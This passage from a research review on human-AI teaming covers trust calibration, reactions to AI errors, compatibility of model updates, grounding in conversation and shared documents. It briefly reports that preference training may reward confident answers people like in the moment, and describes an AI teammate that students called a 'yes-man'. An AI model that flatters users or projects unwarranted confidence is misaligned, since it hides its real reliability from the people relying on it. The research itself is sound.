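The experiment's closest measure of confidence was a question about whether participants expected their solution to rank in the top tenth. Those with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect this than people working alone without it, although their work was better. This may not be underconfidence, because participants didn't know about the other conditions. If they assumed that everyone had the same tool, they had no reason to expect it to improve their rank. They also answered after submitting their work, so their answers cannot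 show whether confidence affected how they worked, as research on team efficacy would require.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), by Ju and Aral, uses field experiments to compare people who work with an AI agent and people who work with another person. One question is whether people send fewer interpersonal messages and more messages about the task when their partner is an AI. They might do so because an AI partner does not need the rapport, encouragement and help in resolving conflicts that a human partner needs, and they could spend the time saved on the work.

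Counting messages cannot establish how much trust or cohesion a team has. Two old friends may exchange few friendly messages because they don't need to reassure each other, while two colleagues who distrust each other may exchange many polite ones. In larger teams, people who get used to skipping pleasantries with an AI might also start skipping them with one another, and so lose some of the contact that keeps a human team together. An experiment with one person and one agent cannot detect this effect because the person has no human teammates.

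### Trust over several weeks

Emergent states take time to develop, but most experiments on mixed teams last less than an hour. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain that research often covers only one phase of a team's development or one problem, such as trust calibration, and overlooks how teams adapt.

In earlier research on repeated teamwork, McNeese, Demir and others made an AI one of the three members of a simulated drone crew. According to Schmutz and colleagues, crews with an AI coordinated worse than crews of either expert or novice humans, and members were less likely to volunteer information or ask for it. Across the studies they reviewed, trust in AI teammates tended to fall over time, while trust in all-human teams tended to grow. They attribute the fall to people's high initial expectations of AI.

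Trust in an AI system can fall because the team has learned how reliable the system is. Suppose a firefighting crew first believes that the system is right about the houses 90 per cent of the time, then lowers its estimate to the correct figure of 60. A study that recorded only trust would make the team appear to be getting worse. Researchers also need to record the system's reliability, preferably for each kind of task.

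In *Out of sync*, Nixon and colleagues followed 48 students in 17 teams through five weekly sessions, four of which they analysed. Each session included about ten minutes of chat with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. In nine teams, the AI questioned agreements that came too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members to speak and drew attention to contributions that others had ignored. The researchers assigned the AI's two roles at random and limited it to about 30 per cent of the turns.

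Students rated the AI as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more. How much they had trusted AI before the study did not predict these ratings. Nixon and colleagues conclude that students kept recalibrating their judgements to what the AI did. The ratings did follow the AI's behaviour, but the amount of text is a poor measure of reliability. A student could rate an AI that wrote a lot as helpful even when it was often wrong. The researchers also asked about helpfulness rather than trust, so the study supports the claim that opinions of an AI teammate change with experience, but not that they become more accurate.

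The supportive AI received lower helpfulness ratings in every session. Some students called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet teams that worked with it began with a lower opinion of their own collaboration than the other teams and ended with a higher one, so data from only one session would have been misleading.

It isn't clear that the AI deserves credit for the improvement. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the teams may have bonded over coping with an unhelpful teammate. Teams that rated the AI as less helpful did improve more (r = .64), but with 17 teams, the 95 per cent interval runs from about .23 to .86. The AI that teams rated less helpful was also the one in the supportive role, so the effects of its role and its perceived unhelpfulness are hard to separate. The study had no all-human teams, so it cannot show whether having an AI teammate was better or worse than having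 none. The researchers also changed the AI's configuration in both groups after the first session.

Better questionnaires could help future studies distinguish a good session from a growing sense of being a team. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed a scale for each and tested them in three studies with 409 people. The teaming scale covers the person's sense of the team as a whole and the contribution and support of both the person and the AI. Versions for human partners also make comparisons possible. Both scales measure one person's experience, so researchers would still have to show that teammates agree before treating the result as a property of the team.

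### After an error

A single mistake can change how people work with an AI system. Chen and colleagues describe a programmer who accepts an AI assistant's suggestions until some turn out to be wrong. She then asks for explanations and checks the code more carefully. As the assistant proves reliable again, she checks less. Her trust is calibrated if she adjusts her checking to match the assistant's actual reliability.

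People do not always adjust so sensibly. Nixon and colleagues cite research in which people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it make an error, but also research in which they preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The kind of error may matter as well. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* compares messages that omit information with ambiguous ones, in both mixed and all-human teams. Ambiguous messages were particularly damaging to trust and collaboration in mixed teams. The study attributes this partly to the lack of social signals, such as a human spotter pointing as he says "it's getting worse over there".

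Team members also have context for interpreting a human colleague's errors. Chen and colleagues note that people usually keep relying on a capable partner who sometimes makes mistakes, but quickly stop if they suspect deception. An AI system has no comparable reputation, professional role or accountability to help them decide what an error means. A spotter who misreads a map in the dark will probably read it correctly in daylight. An AI system's mistakes may not follow a pattern the crew recognises, so the crew may distrust everything it produces or dismiss a mistake that is likely to recur.

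Withdrawing too soon can make underreliance permanent. Suppose the commander stops using the AI system for a kind of forecast if it gets at least two of the first five wrong. He has about a 66 per cent chance of abandoning the house forecasts, which are right 60 per cent of the time, and an 8 per cent chance of abandoning the wind forecasts, which are right 90 per cent of the time. If he never looks at the wind forecasts again, he cannot discover his mistake, like the manager who stops giving an employee important accounts.

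The AI system could help by showing how uncertain it is. If it showed that its house forecasts were right only 60 per cent of the time, the commander could rely on his own judgement about houses from the start. Chen and colleagues argue that common training methods may discourage this, because they reward responses that people like in the moment, and people may prefer a confident answer. They want developers to judge a system by how well people and AI work together over a series of interactions. Their argument draws on earlier research and a workshop with 70 participants, not on an experiment in repairing trust.

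The commander can also test the AI system in ways he could hardly test a human colleague. He can run it on records of 200 past fires without wasting anyone's time or hurting anyone's feelings, and he can let it keep making forecasts that nobody acts on. Either test would show whether he was right to stop using it, as long as it works the same way in the test as at a fire and no update has changed it since.

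## Shared understanding between people and machines

Several things could count as shared understanding between people and a machine, and a crew can have any one of them without the others. The commander of the firefighting crew may know that the AI system is good at forecasting the wind but bad at forecasting what will happen to the houses. The AI system may store a note that one of the drivers has never taken the forest road. When the wind turns, the other driver may already be heading where the AI system is about to send her.

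*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, a paper from Microsoft Research, separates shared understanding into human mental models, machine representations and compatibility of action. Researchers can ask people what they expect, inspect what the AI system has stored, and observe whether their actions fit together. Compatible action is weak evidence that the mental models and machine representations agree. For example, a driver and an AI system with different plans for a change of wind could work together well on calm days.

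Research on human teams offers only partial guidance on teams that include machines, because it compares one person's knowledge with another's. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2023), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, expect shared mental models to be useful in mixed teams too, but find it unclear how the concept changes when some members are AI agents.

### Learning where a machine fails

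To work well with an AI system, a person needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens to this knowledge when developers improve the system. They give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. Because she doesn't know this, she may make worse decisions about them with the more accurate version.

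In the experiment, people recruited online worked with an AI called Marvin to decide whether objects were defective. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation or pay to have the correct answer computed. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and broke even when they paid for the answer. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Participants could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

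Halfway through the 150 objects, some players received an update that made Marvin right 85 per cent of the time. If the new version made no new errors, teams did better than teams without an update. If it made errors on objects the old version had judged correctly, they did worse, even though Marvin was now more accurate.

The payments show how large the damage could be. Suppose the old version gets 20 of every 100 objects wrong, and a player knows exactly which ones. Suppose also that the new version gets only 15 wrong.

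| What the player does | Accepted | Wrong | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her knowledge of the old version, before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Does the same after an update with no new errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Learns which five more objects are now safe | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |
| Uses her old knowledge after an update whose errors are all new | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Accepts everything after either update | 100 | 15 | $1.00 |

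If all the errors are new, she would do better to forget what she has learned and accept everything. This is an extreme case, but each new error among the objects she trusts costs her 20 cents, because she loses 16 cents instead of gaining 4.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example, C is 1 if the new version makes no new errors and 65/80, or about 0.81, if all its errors are new. The researchers also trained systems to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The extra data improved all six systems, but C was only between 0.40 and 0.76. At 0.40, the new version gets wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old version got right.

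Developers can reduce this problem by penalizing the new version during training for errors on cases the old version got right. The researchers found that a moderate penalty could make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a strong one reduced accuracy more. Developers could also explain to users what has changed.

The game probably overstates the danger for experts. To isolate the effect of knowing Marvin's weaknesses, the researchers assigned the correct answers at random so that players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. A doctor, however, can sometimes see from the patient's notes that a recommendation is wrong. She is less likely to notice the error if she has stopped reading the notes of patients for whom she trusts the system.

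The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's weaknesses more easily when errors depended on fewer features and were not random. If Marvin's errors were completely random, its accuracy would still be 80 per cent, but even a perfect player could not predict them and would earn nothing on average from the old version. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

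A language model's errors rarely have a mark as visible as the blue squares that players could learn to avoid. Lou and colleagues warn that the model can also change between episodes, for instance because of what it stores from past conversations. If the crew's agent adapts to each person, what one driver learns about its errors may not hold for the other.

### Presuming common ground

Common ground is what the people in a conversation know or assume together, including the knowledge that they share it. If the spotter says that the barn is on fire, the commander might check which barn by asking, "The red one?" Linguists call this checking "grounding". People usually stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their purpose, so the commander won't ask who owns the barn.

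Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether language models also work to establish shared understanding. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and requests for charitable donations. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. The researchers counted follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and requests for clarification. The table shows the percentage of replies containing each.

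| | Emotional support: people | Emotional support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Across the three collections, GPT-3.5's replies were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated her on the responsibility.

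In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, but mostly at different points. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people on timing was about 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost 0 for clarification. People do not fully agree with each other on timing either, scoring about 0.38 on the emotional support conversations.

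Training may be partly responsible, because developers often train models to produce replies that raters prefer. When Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model this way, its timing became less like people's. In the training data, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning about rewarding what people like in the moment.

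Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem, since a teammate who constantly asks questions is almost as hard to work with as one who never does. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of its replies, about one and a half times the human rate, but their timing hardly improved.

Newer models ask for clarification more often. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested whether assistants do so when they need to. The average score was 24 per cent, and 12 older models scored below 10, but the newest ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) similarly found that models trained to reason before answering tended to ask more questions, though older models told to reason step by step asked about as many relevant questions. The tendency to presume common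 ground therefore seems to depend on how developers train and instruct a model, and the figures for GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

### Feeling understood

A good question gives an AI assistant information it needs, but it may also persuade the user that the assistant has understood everything else. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Is That Clear?* (2026) with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing each recommendation, and the others saw it straight away. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

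People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time examining the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no different, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected this change in behavior. Yet 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

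People were more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned a part of the decision that the AI system had asked them about. In the firefighting crew, the system might ask the commander whether he prefers the river road or the main road to a house that the trucks must reach by noon. He chooses the river road, and the plan uses it but gets the trucks there at one o'clock. Because the plan follows his preference, he may not check the arrival time.

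The questions may not have been the only reason people checked less, because the recommendations also reflected their answers and may have looked better as a result. Checking less can be sensible if an assistant that asks questions usually makes fewer mistakes. But the researchers gave both groups the same number of faulty recommendations, so people who checked less ran a greater risk without knowing it. Designers who want to know whether clarifying questions help should therefore measure how many errors users catch as well as how satisfied they are.

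Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, raise a related doubt about using conversation as evidence of shared understanding. In human pairs, descriptions become shorter as partners settle on names for things. People and language models can also settle on the same names, but the model may only be repeating words from earlier in the conversation. If the commander and the AI system both call a row of houses "the terrace", he can't tell whether they mean the same row until the system has to send a truck there.

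Poelitz and colleagues built a puzzle that a person and an AI can solve only by acting together, keeping track of what has changed and correcting errors. In a study with GPT-4.1, the puzzle reproduced known patterns from human pairs but revealed clear differences. People may contribute to some of the difficulty. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. Even a model that grounds its replies perfectly could form an inaccurate representation of the task if its user leaves mistakes uncorrected.

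### Information nobody asks for

Members of a good team share information before anyone asks for it. McNeese, Demir and others studied simulated drone crews and found that members volunteered and requested less information when one of them was an AI.

Having to ask an AI system for information works less well than being told, because a person has to know that there may be something to ask about. Suppose the firefighting crew's AI system reports a change in the wind only when a driver asks. If she asks every ten minutes, she will learn of a change five minutes late on average. Asking every two minutes cuts the average delay to one minute but interrupts her 30 times an hour. The system could instead tell her as soon as the wind changes and otherwise stay silent, but it would need a representation of her job, including her need for the wind direction, as well as of the weather.

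Some current agents correct people without being asked. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a group of AI agents under a lead agent. When the person said that no data had yet been collected, the lead agent pointed to the files on disk. It also noticed when the person gave the wrong data folder and when a value was off by a factor of ten.

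The person and the agents caught each other's mistakes. The lead agent introduced between 45 and 61 per cent of all errors, possibly because it did much of the work. Excluding errors that members caught in their own work, the person and the lead agent each accounted for 18 per cent of corrections in the first experiment. The person accounted for 8 per cent and the lead agent for 25 per cent in the second, and for 18 and 22 per cent respectively in the third. These shares do not show how many errors everyone missed.

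Agents also have to be compatible with one another. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, studied a person working with two agents and found that the agents' joint work got worse when their models were incompatible. The commander of a crew with two AI systems would therefore need to understand how the systems might conflict and how each might fail.

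Better understanding does not guarantee better results. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, particularly when making decisions. A lack of common ground is one possible reason. But a commander who understands an AI system's forecasts perfectly may still not improve on them if his own forecasts are never better.

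### The same documents

People and agents who can read the same files may still not share a model of the work. Many software projects now include a context file that tells coding agents about the project. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), cited in *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, found that such files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success on tasks. The files may add little because agents can find many of the same facts in the code. The study measured how agents perform on tasks, so the files could still help people coordinate with agents.

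The Microsoft paper looks at coordination more directly, through two research teams and the authors' own group. In one small scientific team working with biological data, members and agents shared a repository of notes, definitions and earlier work. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one question, although they all had access to the repository. Discussing such questions helped the members agree, but much of the discussion was never recorded in the files. Colleagues who later took over the work often received the code without the reasons behind it.

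The other team, seven people working on machine learning, set objectives every quarter and reviewed their work every two weeks. Members sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective when they had different ideas about priorities or what would count as success, and they often noticed only at the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

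The authors' group kept its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a repository that its agents could read. The agents consulted the written goals first, but these often lagged behind the group's thinking. More recent ideas might be in the 186 transcripts, but members found it hard to tell what an agent had taken into account.

These cases suggest that access to the same documents is not enough for a shared model. People and agents may overlook a file, interpret it differently or follow it after it has gone out of date. Suppose the firefighting crew's plan tells everyone to protect the village before the forest. At noon, the commander hears of campers in the forest and radios the drivers to go there first. Nobody changes the plan, so the AI system keeps sending trucks to the village. Testing whether the commander and the AI system can repeat the written plan would show perfect agreement,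 but asking each of them where the next truck should go would show that they disagree.

Documents work better when the file itself is evidence of the fact in question. In the X-ray experiments, the files on disk proved that the team had collected data, whatever the person remembered. A file that states a goal can prove only that somebody once wrote it down. Chen and colleagues think AI systems could help teams keep track of their evidence, assumptions and reasons for decisions, but stress that designers would have to build this in deliberately.

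### Keeping the record current

The Microsoft researchers describe the problem as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. The crew builds a basis for working together when it agrees to put the village first, and acts on it by sending the trucks. It drifts when the commander changes the priority and the AI system does not register the change. It rebuilds if the commander updates the plan, or if the AI system asks whether the village still comes first. The stages can overlap, and members do not have to agree on everything. A driver and an AI system may disagree about how the fire started and still work together.

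A document can become unreliable even when its contents go out of date slowly. Suppose a plan contains ten decisions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going out of date in any week. After four weeks, each decision has an 81 per cent chance of still being current (0.95⁴), but the chance that all ten are current is only about 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰). If an agent's next action depends on two of the decisions, the chance that at least one is out of date is about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸). Asking the team about those two would remove most of the danger without a review of the whole plan.

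The researchers recommend such checks at "consequential moments", when an action rests on a document that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. Handing work to a colleague is one example, and sending the crew's only truck across a bridge that may soon burn would be another. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people who have answered a question may examine the result less carefully. After confirming what the agent's plan should achieve, a team would therefore still need somebody to check the plan itself.

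The paper describes its cases as illustrations and says nobody has tested the framework prospectively. One of the cases is the authors' own workplace, and AI helped analyse the interviews with the other two teams. Researchers could test the framework by giving two sets of teams the same agents and documents, but having the agents in only one set confirm old decisions before consequential actions. They could then compare how many serious mistakes the teams made and how much time the teams spent answering questions.
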